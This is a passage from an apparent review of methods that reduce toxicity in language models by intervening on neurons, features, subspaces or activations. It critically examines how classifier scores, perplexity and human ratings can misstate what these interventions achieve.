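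A neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 separates the two sets better than chance. AurA multiplies its response by

$$1 - 2(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

For a neuron with an AUROC of 0.8, the factor is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so a response of 2.5 becomes 1.0. A neuron that separates the sentences no better than chance keeps its full response, while AurA would silence one that separates them perfectly. The strongest damping factors were between roughly 0.2 and 0.3, corresponding to AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.9. The factors never change, so developers can build them into the weights once and then run the model as usual.

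Suau and colleagues tested AurA on seven models with 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They measured toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which an open classifier built on the language model RoBERTa labelled at least one of 25 continuations toxic. In Mistral-7B, the share fell from 38.0% to 17.3%, and perplexity rose from 6.2 to 7.0. The share fell proportionally more for non-toxic prompts (from 28.3% to 8.8%) than for toxic ones (from 73.8% to 48.6%). GPT-2 XL, the oldest model, had the smallest drop, from 38.2% to 28.9%. Suau and colleagues also had people compare the output with and without AurA.

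Two comparisons suggest that AurA's gradual damping and its choice of neurons both matter. When Suau and colleagues silenced every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 in MPT-7B, perplexity rose above 1,000, meaning the model could no longer predict ordinary text. When they damped random neurons instead, perplexity got worse but the toxicity measure hardly changed. The neurons that respond to Jigsaw's toxic comments therefore have a particular influence on how the classifier scores the output.

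Suau and colleagues tested AurA on another model, Falcon-7B-instruct, by putting twelve instructions designed to provoke toxic text in front of the prompts. On average, AurA halved the toxicity measure, but when the instruction was to write like a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", the measure fell only from 76.7% to 69.7%. They suggest that the Jigsaw comments they used to find the neurons may not capture foolishness and unethical behaviour.

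### Whether toxicity sits in one place

Yang and colleagues tested whether toxicity is a part of the model that researchers could find and switch off, as the work on "toxic neurons" might suggest. They trained GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with the pairs that Lee and colleagues had created, and used Detoxify to score each model's continuations of the challenge prompts. They then picked the 256 neurons in each model whose vectors were most similar to the toxic direction.

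The researchers used activation patching to isolate the contribution of these neurons. In the original model, they set only these neurons to their average activations from the DPO-trained model. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, the patched model should be nearly as non-toxic as the DPO-trained one.

Patching the 256 neurons reproduced only part of DPO's effect. In GPT-2 Medium, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.210, while patching lowered it to 0.465, about 24% of the full effect. The share was 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Under a stricter definition that counted only neurons whose vectors clearly represented toxic words, the share was below 2% in every model except GPT-2.

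The rest of the effect came from small changes in very many neurons. Training can reduce toxicity by weakening neurons' contributions towards the toxic direction or by strengthening contributions away from it, and Yang and colleagues found both. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO, while the others contributed more and partly offset the reduction. When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons that contributed less, the score fell further than with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and not quite as far in Llama and Gemma.

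However, some neurons matter more than others. The chosen 256 are about 0.26% of the 98,304 neurons of this kind in GPT-2 Medium, yet they accounted for about a quarter of the effect. Toxicity is partly concentrated in this model, but not enough for a small set of neurons to account for what training does. This also explains why AurA, which damps many neurons by varying amounts, can lower the score more than silencing a few does.

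A direction can still be useful when no small group of neurons produces it, because many neurons can each contribute a little to it. Yang and colleagues found that subtracting the probe's *W* lowered the score in all four models, for example from 0.488 to 0.260 in Gemma-2-2B. But they used the same *W* to define both the toxic neurons and the "toxic" part of every other neuron's contribution, so their study maps where the model represents what Jigsaw's raters labelled toxic. A probe trained on other raters' labels could give a different map.

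### Features and subspaces

Later methods differ mostly in what researchers look for inside the model. One option is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden state as a sum of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Each feature has its own direction, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a kind of word, so a researcher can look up which texts activate a feature before deciding whether to suppress it.

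Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used this approach with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B in *Breaking Bad Tokens*. (They are a different team from the Goyal and colleagues who compared pools of raters.) To find the right features, they wrote a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory words, fed it to the model, and noted which features responded most often. They discarded irrelevant ones by hand, then subtracted a feature's direction from the hidden state at several strengths.

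At the highest strength, Gemma's continuations of the challenge prompts had an average Detoxify score of 0.11. Yang and colleagues had measured 0.488 with the same model, prompts and classifier but no intervention, so the score probably fell by more than three-quarters. A language model rated 250 continuations about as fluent as before.

In GPT-2 Small, the score fell almost to zero at high intervention strengths, but nearly all of the output was incoherent. Classifiers give gibberish a low score because it contains nothing offensive, so a score close to zero may only mean that the model no longer writes coherent text. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning can miss this problem, since GPT-2 Small's results on them hardly changed at the strength that made its output incoherent.

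Goyal and colleagues also asked a steered chat version of Gemma about the history of swear words and the harm that slurs do. The model answered much as it had without steering, but it censored or altered some of the swear words and slurs. The researchers regard this as the ideal outcome. Steering can therefore lower the toxicity score of a harmless explanation that contained no insult.

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, looked for a toxic subspace, which is a set of several directions. They compared the model's response to toxic and non-toxic texts, layer by layer, and extracted the main directions in which the responses differed. To decide which directions were toxic, they listed the tokens closest to each one and calculated what share of them appeared on a list of bad words:

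$$\text{toxicity of a direction} = \frac{\text{closest tokens on the list}}{\text{closest tokens examined}}$$

They combined the directions with the highest shares into a subspace and removed it from the weights. If *P* is the matrix that picks out the part of a vector lying in the subspace, each weight matrix *V* becomes $(I-P)V$, where *I* is the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged. In two dimensions, removing the direction (1, 0) turns (0.7, 0.3) into (0, 0.3). In GPT-2 Medium, the subspace had 4 of the 1,024 dimensions, and removing it lowered the average Detoxify score from 0.480 to 0.208. Removing random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

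Duan and colleagues report that their method did much better than DPO, which only reached 0.363. But they trained with 2,000 pairs, about a third as many as Lee and colleagues used. With longer training, DPO lowered Detoxify's score for the same model by 61% in Yang and colleagues' experiments, compared with 57% for the subspace method here.

The list of bad words limits what the method can find. The method would discard a direction that represents polite contempt, because none of the closest tokens would be on the list. It can also pick up words that are not toxic. In OPT-6.7B, the tokens closest to the second direction of the subspace included "male" and "female" alongside words for sexual violence. Removing such a direction could make the model write about women and men less often or less naturally. This could also lower the score, since classifiers sometimes rate text as more toxic than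 it is when it contains terms for groups of people.

### Feedback, attention heads and gates

Other recent methods concentrate on how and when to intervene. One problem with steering several layers is that each layer works on the output of the layers before it, which the intervention has already changed. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, built on transport maps, which move the activations of toxic texts to where those of non-toxic texts lie. They adjusted the push with a rule that engineers use to keep a machine at a set temperature or speed. At layer *k*, they measured the remaining gap $g_k$ between the average activations of the two sets and set the push to

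$$a\,g_k + b\,(g_0 + g_1 + \dots + g_{k-1}) + c\,(g_k - g_{k-1})$$

The first term responds to the current gap, the second to the gaps left over from earlier layers, and the third to how quickly the gap is changing. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* set their relative strength. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of continuations that the RoBERTa classifier used for AurA labeled toxic fell from 4.17% to 0.51%. Most of the drop came from the transport map. Without the second and third terms, the share was 0.68%. Results varied by about 0.2 percentage points between runs.

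Wang, Chen and colleagues (*CausalDetox*, 2026) intervened on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Many earlier methods choose the heads whose activations best predict the toxicity label, but a head can predict toxicity without causing it. Wang and colleagues instead estimated the probability that a head is both necessary and sufficient for toxic output, meaning the output would be toxic with the head's signal and non-toxic without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case, so they calculated a lower limit on this probability from recorded activations, under assumptions about what else influences them. They report up to 5.34% more toxicity reduction than with the methods they compared.

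The choice of examples may matter more than this modest gain. Each example pairs a toxic sentence with a non-toxic paraphrase, and some pairs are based on implicit hate speech. Toxic and non-toxic comments from a website differ in topic, dialect and the groups they mention, and a direction that separates their activations can reflect any of these differences. Paraphrases should share a topic, so the difference between their activations is more likely to reflect wording. However, another language model wrote the paraphrases for the implicit hate speech, so the target partly reflects what that model produces as non-toxic wording.

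Steering can also damage harmless text if it applies to everything a model writes. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, added a gate that decides for each token how strongly to steer. If *t* is the token's hidden state, *T*(*t*) its steered version and *h* the gate's value, the model continues with

$$(1-h)\,t + h\,T(t)$$

A gate value of 0.05 leaves the hidden state almost unchanged, and a value of 0.95 applies nearly the full steering. The gate is a linear probe trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. It was tested on separate prompts designed to provoke toxic output. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, a steering method called LinEAS lowered the toxicity measure from 25.5% to 9.8% without the gate and to 4.0% with it. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge dropped by little more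 than one percentage point.

The gate protects only text that it learned from its training examples to treat as harmless. If it reacts to friendly swearing or to words typical of a dialect, the model will steer those passages most strongly.

### The same labels as target and grader

The table lists where each method got its idea of toxicity and which classifier graded the result.

| Method | Source of the "toxic" labels | Classifier used for grading | Human ratings with the main results |
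|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a probe's direction (Lee and colleagues) | Jigsaw comments | Perspective | No |
| DPO (Lee and colleagues) | Text generated with the Jigsaw probe | Perspective | No |
| AurA (Suau and colleagues) | Jigsaw comments | RoBERTa classifier | Yes |
| Patching neurons (Yang and colleagues) | Jigsaw probe and the DPO pairs made with one | Detoxify | No |
| Sparse autoencoder features (Goyal and colleagues) | Handwritten string of profane and derogatory words | Detoxify | No |
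| Toxic subspace (Duan and colleagues) | Pairs of texts, then a list of bad words | Detoxify | No |
| Feedback control (Nguyen and colleagues) | Toxic and non-toxic texts, as in an earlier steering study | RoBERTa classifier and two language models | No |
| Gated steering (Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues) | RealToxicityPrompts sentences, which Perspective had scored | RoBERTa classifier | No |

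All three classifiers learned from comments labelled for Jigsaw. The target in the first four methods and in gated steering also derives from Jigsaw's labels or Perspective's scores. The research is circular in these cases because the same family of labels determines both what the researchers suppress and how they measure success.

Suau and colleagues examined the training data of several classifiers to rule out overlap with the sentences they had used to find neurons. But according to their own list, the classifier they chose, because it agreed best with Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's 2018, 2019 and 2020 collections, and the sentences came from the 2018 collection.

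Circularity is a problem because the direction an intervention removes and the classifier that scores the result can share the same mistakes. Suppose a classifier adds 0.3 for hostility and 0.6 for swearing, because most of the hostile comments it was trained on also contained swear words. A hostile text with swearing then scores 0.9. A probe trained on the same comments will find a direction that mostly represents swearing, and subtracting it might remove the swear words but leave the hostility. The score would then fall to 0.3 and appear to improve by two-thirds, although the text is as hostile as before. For the same change, the score from a classifier that adds 0.7 for hostility and 0.2 for swearing would fall only from 0.9 to 0.7.

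Using word lists instead of Jigsaw's labels does not avoid the problem. Goyal and colleagues and Duan and colleagues searched for directions associated with bad words, then graded the output with Detoxify, which also penalises profanity. A single probe has also influenced other studies through the pairs that Lee and colleagues generated. Yang and colleagues trained their models on these pairs, and Goyal and colleagues used a sample of them to train the models they compared with their own method.

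An intervention may not lower the score even when the probe and the classifier share labels, because the probe works on hidden states and the classifier on finished text, and a change in one may not show up in the other. Intervening on random neurons or random subspaces had little effect on the score, so the labels do help researchers find parts of the model that affect what it writes. Using the same labels twice would do no harm if they closely matched what readers find toxic. The only problem is that researchers can't use the score to find where the labels are wrong.

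A measure that doesn't use the classifier can give some idea of how much the score overstates an improvement. Suau and colleagues also used HONEST, which counts completions containing words from a dictionary of hurtful terms. AurA reduced this count in every model, but by less than it reduced the classifier's measure. In Mistral-7B, the count fell by 15% and the classifier's measure by 54%. However, HONEST uses simple sentence templates as prompts, so the gap may come from the prompts instead of the measure.

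Nguyen and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they used both the RoBERTa classifier and a general-purpose language model to assess the output for the same prompts. The language model flagged 13.4% of Gemma's original continuations as toxic and 2.9% of the steered ones, so most of the improvement also appeared on this second measure. But the language model flagged about three times as many continuations as the classifier before steering, and almost six times as many after. Steering therefore reduced the toxicity flagged by the classifier by a larger proportion than the toxicity flagged by the language model.

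## Different changes that produce the same fall in the score

Suppose a classifier flags 10.8% of a model's texts as toxic before an intervention and 4.8% afterwards. These percentages alone don't show whether the model is writing fewer toxic texts or just as many in a form that the classifier misses.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and their arithmetic also works for toxicity. The share of texts that the classifier flags is

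$$F = r\,s + (1-r)\,f$$

The true rate *r* is the share of texts that raters would judge toxic. The sensitivity *s* is the share of those texts that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless texts that it flags. A change in any of the three can lower *F*, as three cases with invented numbers show.

### Fewer toxic texts or fewer detected ones

| | True rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flagged share | Flagged texts that are toxic | Unflagged texts that are toxic |
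|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, before | 20% | 0.9 | 0.02 | 19.6% | 92% | 2.5% |
| Case 1, after | 1% | 0.9 | 0.02 | 2.9% | 31% | 0.1% |
| Case 2, before | 10% | 0.9 | 0.02 | 10.8% | 83% | 1.1% |
| Case 2, after | 10% | 0.3 | 0.02 | 4.8% | 63% | 7.4% |

In case 1, the intervention cuts the share of toxic texts to a twentieth of its earlier level, but it cuts the flagged share only to about a seventh, because the classifier still flags 2% of the harmless texts. The score therefore understates the improvement. Even if the model produced no toxic texts, the flagged share would be 2%.

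In case 2, the model writes as many toxic texts as before, but the intervention has removed their swear words. The classifier relied on those words, so it now catches only three toxic texts in ten, and the flagged share falls by more than half. Removing the swear words would probably also reduce false alarms about friendly swearing. If the false-positive rate dropped to 0.01, the flagged share would be 3.9%. The example assumes that raters object to the milder wording as much as to the original.

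To find out which case applies, a researcher could have people read texts that the classifier does not flag. In case 1, raters would find about 7 toxic texts in a sample of 300 before the intervention and almost none after it. In case 2, they would find about 3 before and 22 after. In this second case, equally toxic texts get different scores before and after the intervention, which psychometricians call a failure of measurement invariance. Reading the flagged texts would not distinguish the cases, because the share of them that are toxic falls in both. That share also fell in practice when Welbl and colleagues had people read the output of detoxified models.

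### A change that some readers like and others don't

In case 3, the classifier exactly reproduces how often the raters in its pool object. Group A makes up 80% of the pool and group B makes up 20%. The intervention lowers group A's objection rate from 60% of texts to 20%, but raises group B's from 20% to 30%. The pooled rate falls from 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22%.

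The score has fallen by more than half, although group B finds the text worse than before. This could happen if the model replaced swear words, which group B hardly minded, with condescending remarks about group B. If the proportions in the pool were reversed, the pooled rate would be 28% before and after, and a researcher would conclude that the intervention had done nothing. Collecting more labels from the same mixed pool would only make the estimate of the pooled rate more precise. To detect the problem, researchers need to record which group each rater belongs to and compare the groups' ratings.

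### Correcting for known error rates

If the classifier's error rates are known, researchers can solve the formula for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, worked this out for medical tests:

$$r = \frac{F-f}{s-f}$$

In case 1, the correction turns the flagged shares of 19.6% and 2.88% back into the true rates of 20% and 1%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the same correction to an East African study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The rapid test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a false-positive rate of 0.031, so the corrected estimate was 2.4%. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the false-positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV. Toxicity researchers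 would have the same difficulty after a successful intervention, when toxic texts are about as rare as false alarms.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. (This is not the team that steered GPT-2 away from a toxic direction.) People label a sample of the answers, and the researchers estimate the grader's error rates by comparing its verdicts with those labels. In one example, about 200 labelled answers are enough for a confidence interval ten percentage points wide. An interval of that width would be adequate for measuring a fall from 52% to 22%, but not one from 3% to 1%.

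The correction allows the true rate to differ between the labelled sample and the new texts, but Lee, Zeng and colleagues have to assume that the error rates stay the same. In case 2, the intervention changes them. If a researcher measured the sensitivity of 0.9 before the intervention and used it again afterwards, the corrected rate would be (0.048 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or 3.2%. The corrected figures would show toxicity falling by 68%, when it has not changed. The uncorrected flagged share fell by 56%, so the correction makes the error worse here. The correction gives the true rate of 10% only if the researcher uses the new sensitivity of 0.3.

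A negative corrected rate can reveal this mistake. For example, the corrected rate would be below zero if the classifier flagged 1% of the new texts and the researcher still assumed a false-positive rate of 2%. Edwards and colleagues explain that this happens when the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did in a study of scientific peer review. For a detoxified model, doing so would hide evidence that the error rates have changed and suggest that the model produced no toxic text.

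*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly reused error rates can distort a real comparison. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and a third, Mistral Large, marked the answers. Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Mistral Large was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and the correction magnified the resulting error.

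The correction magnifies the raw gap because it divides by *s* − *f*. With the shared error rates, *s* − *f* was about 0.38, so the corrected gap was about 2.6 times as large as the raw one. Separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but made the estimate very imprecise. For Gemma's answers, *s* − *f* was then only about 0.09, so a one-percentage-point error in the numerator became an error of about eleven points in Gemma's corrected result. The confidence interval for the difference between the models ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

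Fiedler got better results with PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels. It takes the rate that people found in a labelled sample of a model's own output, then adjusts it according to how the grader's verdicts on that sample differ from its verdicts on all the output. The less reliable the grader is, the smaller the adjustment. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The study graded answers as right or wrong, and a model before and after steering may differ less than Gemma and Qwen do. Its advice to measure the classifier's errors separately on each model's output, and to report the difference, still applies to detoxification.

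Another correction, which Wu and Resnick (2024) discuss in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, assumes that a text with a given score is as likely to be toxic in the new collection as in the old one. In case 1, it would assume that 92% of flagged texts and 2.5% of unflagged ones were still toxic after the intervention, and so estimate a true rate of 5% instead of 1%. In Wu and Resnick's simulations, the wrong assumption caused much larger errors with a weak classifier. When the true rate was 60%, the estimate was 53% with a strong classifier and 24% with a weak one. But a classifier that was strong on the original model's output may be weak on the new output, as in case 2, where both assumptions fail.

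None of these methods would help group B in case 3. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people agree on the right label or have a rule for settling disagreements. With a rule based on the pooled ratings, even a perfect correction would give 52% and 22%.

### Blander, repetitive or empty text

An intervention can also make toxic texts rarer by making the output worse overall. Suppose 10% of a model's texts are toxic, and the intervention turns a random half of its output into harmless gibberish. Raters would find 5% of the texts toxic, and a classifier with the error rates of case 1 would flag 5.4% instead of 10.8%, provided it never flagged gibberish. Both results would correctly show that toxicity had halved. But 10% of the intelligible texts would still be toxic, and half of the output would be useless. Researchers can detect this by asking raters whether each text makes sense and calculating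 the toxic share of those that do.

A toxicity score can fall because the model writes less. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) retrained GPT-2 XL on detoxified text and found that its continuations became shorter on average. Some were empty because the model immediately produced the token that ends a text. An empty continuation contains nothing toxic, and a short one has less room for an insult. Researchers should therefore report lengths and compare continuations of similar length.

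Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tried several methods of steering models to write about simple topics such as coffee or yoga. All of them produced repetition at the highest strengths. A sentence about a favourite author, for example, continued with "the one and only" over and over. Asking the model to mention the topic damaged the text less than any of these methods did.

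In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested steering on a more practical task, summarising chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered thirteen models towards or away from toxicity, positive sentiment, simple language and particular topics. Steering towards toxicity damaged the summaries most. The models had been trained to avoid toxic language, and they still avoided it at low steering strengths. At high strengths, they often produced loops of toxic words instead of a summary.

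The study is less informative about detoxification, which pushes in the opposite direction. The unsteered summaries contained almost no toxicity, so steering away from it made no measurable difference. But strong steering can damage text in either direction. In a check on summaries steered towards simpler or more complex language, a language model rated their fluency at 0.98 out of 1 without steering, 0.45 at a strength of 2 and 0.38 at a strength of −2. Because summaries have a source text, Braun and colleagues could also see that strong steering led models to invent facts that suited the intended tone. The open-ended continuations in RealToxicityPrompts have no source to check against.

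Steering Qwen 3 32B towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative, although steering it towards negative sentiment did not make them more toxic. So the toxic direction seems to include some general negativity. If subtracting that direction has the reverse effect, which the study does not establish, a detoxified model might avoid criticism and bad news as well as insults. Researchers could test this by asking the detoxified model for a complaint or an unfavourable review and having raters judge whether the result is still critical.

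### Avoided topics

A model's score can also fall because it writes less often about topics on which more of its texts are toxic. Suppose 20% of its texts are about immigration, and 30% of those are toxic, compared with 5% of its other texts. The overall rate is then 10%. If an intervention reduces the share of texts about immigration to 2%, the overall rate falls to 5.5%, even though the rates for immigration and for other topics haven't changed.

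Some evidence suggests that detoxification makes models worse at handling certain topics. Welbl and colleagues removed documents with high Perspective scores from web text, trained models on the rest, and compared how well these models and an ordinary one predicted Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The ordinary model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors equally well. The filtered models were worse at both, but their performance fell more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, it fell most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the ordinary model had predicted best.

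Poor prediction of these sentences does not prove that a model avoids the topic in its own writing. To check this, researchers would have to count how often each topic appears in the output before and after the intervention, and compare toxicity within each topic. They could also ask the model for a text about a particular group to see whether it can still write a good one.

### What perplexity misses

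The usual check for side effects is perplexity. For example, *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) reports that an intervention reduced toxicity by 29% to 38% in three models with moderate increases in perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gives to the *i*-th token after reading the earlier ones. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles does not measure the quality of what the model itself writes. Some researchers instead calculate it on the model's output, often with a second model doing the predicting.

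Perplexity on the output can improve when the text gets worse. Suppose a phrase has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.05, which gives a perplexity of 20. If the model repeats the phrase three more times, the repeated tokens are easy to predict. If each has a probability of 0.8, the perplexity of the whole text falls to 2.5. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that perplexity also fell in real text as more repetition was added. Dull, predictable sentences also get low perplexity.

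Perplexity can also understate fluency. A polite reply to an abusive prompt is unexpected, so it can have high perplexity even if it is well written. In *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022), the detoxification method's output had more than twice the perplexity of an earlier method's output, but human readers judged it at least as fluent.

Counting repeated word pairs is a better test for loops. Braun and colleagues divided the number of different word pairs in a text by the total number of pairs. "The one and only the one and only" has seven pairs, of which four are different, so it scores 0.57. In their experiments, this measure responded to moderate steering sooner than perplexity did. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate each output as incoherent, awkward or fluent, because they expected perplexity to miss some readability problems.

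A fluent text on a different subject would pass all these checks. Even perplexity on text about the avoided subject may hardly change, as Welbl and colleagues proved for filters that discard some of a model's output and let it try again. If a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least *ε*, it can multiply the perplexity of an *n*-token text by at most

$$\varepsilon^{-1/n}$$

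Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 texts about actresses, so *ε* is 0.01. For a text of 100 tokens, the perplexity can rise by at most 4.7%, such as from 20 to 20.9. A researcher would probably consider that rise negligible, even though the model would almost never produce a text about an actress. The proof covers filters on finished output, but Welbl and colleagues warn that a small change in perplexity can hide similar losses after other kinds of detoxification.

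## What readers and dialect tests show after detoxification

A classifier's scores don't show which toxic texts it misses, so people have to read the output. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues had people read the output of a model with 1.4 billion weights that they had trained on web text. They tested three detoxification methods, alone and in combination.

For training-set filtering, they removed every document with a Perspective score above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. At the strictest threshold, 0.05, only 22% of the documents remained. For output filtering, they left the model unchanged, generated up to four continuations of a prompt, and scored them with a second classifier. They kept the first continuation that scored below 0.01 or, if none did, the lowest-scoring of the four.

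Only PPLM (plug and play language model) changes the activations of a trained model. Welbl and colleagues trained a linear probe on Jigsaw's comments. As the model generated text, they repeatedly adjusted its hidden state to lower the probe's toxicity estimate, with a penalty for moving the word probabilities too far from the original ones.

| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Rank correlation between Perspective and raters |
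|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Training-set filtering (0.05) | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Output filtering | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Both kinds of filtering | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Both kinds of filtering and PPLM | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

Used alone, PPLM lowered the toxicity probability the least, and adding it to both filters changed neither figure. The largest reductions in this study are therefore evidence more about filtering than about internal interventions.

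### Human ratings of the output

Welbl and colleagues selected 300 continuations for each setting, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each one. The continuations were up to 100 tokens long and ended with a complete sentence, which avoids the cut-off words found in the standard benchmark.

The raters also saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity. Under their instructions, after the prompt "Poor people don't deserve to live", the continuation "in nice houses" is toxic and "in squalor" is not. A classifier that scores only the continuation has nothing hostile to detect in either case.

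The researchers discarded the "not sure" answers, about 1% of all answers, and averaged the rest, counting "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the original model's output and 0.48 for all the output combined, so the raters disagreed about machine-written text roughly as much as annotators usually disagree about online comments.

A random sample would have contained very few texts with high scores, so the researchers included more of them and gave them less weight in the averages. To protect the raters, they capped the share of texts scoring above 0.5 at 30%. Even so, 62% of the raters reported at some point that the task affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic language. This effect on raters is probably one reason human evaluations of toxicity tend to be small.

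The average human rating and the average Perspective score fell together, and they ranked the methods in nearly the same order. This is good evidence for the rater claim because the sample also included texts with low Perspective scores, about 105 of the 300 in each setting coming from the lowest quarter of the scale. If detoxification had only hidden toxicity from the classifier, raters should have found more toxic texts in that quarter. In the invented example of a model that stops swearing but stays hostile, 7.4% of the unflagged texts were toxic, which would be about eight in 105. These texts would also have counted heavily in the average, since most of a detoxified model's output has low scores.

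The raters noticed little damage to the writing. The share of texts they found comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt differed by at most a few percentage points between methods. But PPLM sometimes produces repetitive text, and the researchers removed its most repetitive samples before the raters saw them.

### High scores after strong detoxification

Although the averages agreed, raters and Perspective often disagreed about the texts with the highest scores. Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong detoxification, raters considered most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 harmless. With both filters in use, these high-scoring texts included a description of a Belgian-style ale (0.90), an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95) and a review of a music program called Idiot B+ (0.81).

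As toxic texts become rarer, false alarms inevitably make up a larger share of the flagged texts. This result is therefore consistent with successful detoxification, but it does mean that further reductions in the score may not benefit readers. With all three methods combined, only three of the sampled texts scored 0.75 or more, too few to tell whether the last improvements were real.

Many of the remaining high scores went to texts that mention minorities. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the original model to 30.2% after training-set filtering, and the share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The share for "gay" could rise this much even if the filtered model wrote about gay people no more often. If the number of flagged texts without the word fell to a tenth and the number with it stayed the same, the share would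 rise from 4.1% to 30%. One of the researchers read 50 continuations to estimate how many were false alarms, and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

Lowering the score further at this stage would partly train the model not to mention gay people. The correlations in the table suggest the same problem with filtering, since Perspective's scores matched the raters' judgments less well after each kind of filtering than before. The scores matched slightly better after PPLM, possibly because PPLM left more toxic text for Perspective to detect.

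### AurA's pairwise comparison

To evaluate AurA, which damps neurons that respond to toxic comments, Suau and colleagues gave each of seven models 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts and generated a continuation of each with and without AurA. Five people from a pool of 108 compared each pair and decided which continuation contained more "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language", or whether both contained the same amount. This wording covers only the first half of Jigsaw's definition, so the raters didn't have to predict whether anyone would leave a discussion. They also chose the continuation that fitted the prompt more coherently.

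| Model | AurA less toxic | Original less toxic | AurA more coherent | Original more coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 28% | 23% | 29% | 30% |
| Falcon-7B | 44% | 10% | 8% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% | 12% | 10% | 39% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37% | 10% | 7% | 50% |
| Average of all seven | 35% | 14% | 14% | 32% |

In the remaining pairs, 51% for toxicity and 54% for coherence, the raters found no difference.

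AurA clearly reduced toxicity in six of the seven models. For GPT-2 XL, the difference between 28 pairs and 23 is well within chance. Suau and colleagues mark this result as statistically significant, but their test checks whether the three possible answers were equally common. The large number of ties is enough to make that test significant, regardless of which continuation was less toxic.

The loss of coherence alone probably doesn't explain why the treated text seemed less toxic. When both continuations were equally coherent, the one with AurA was less toxic in 35% of pairs and more toxic in only 6%.

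### Why 35% against 14% is not a 2.2-fold reduction

Suau and colleagues measured a toxicity reduction of up to 2.2 times with a classifier, and they summarise the human result as about half as much toxicity. The second figure doesn't confirm the first, because the two measure different things. The human figure counts how often people judged one text less toxic than another, and many different toxicity rates could produce it.

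Suppose that every text is either toxic or harmless. The original is then toxic in the 35% of pairs where AurA won and in any tied pairs where both texts are toxic. The raters didn't record how many ties were of this kind, and the size of the reduction depends on it:

| Pairs in which both texts are toxic | Original toxic | AurA toxic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 14% | 2.5 times |
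| 20% | 55% | 34% | 1.6 times |
| 51% | 86% | 65% | 1.3 times |

The automatic figure is a toxicity probability over 25 continuations, whereas the raters compared two single continuations. The mix of prompts also differed. Half of the prompts in the human study were toxic, and AurA works less well on those. For Mistral-7B, toxicity on the automatic measure would have fallen about 1.8-fold instead of 2.2-fold if half the prompts had been toxic.

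The human comparison therefore confirms that AurA made most of these models less toxic to the raters, but it doesn't show how much less. Measuring that would have required the raters to also judge each text separately.

### Human ratings of steered emotion

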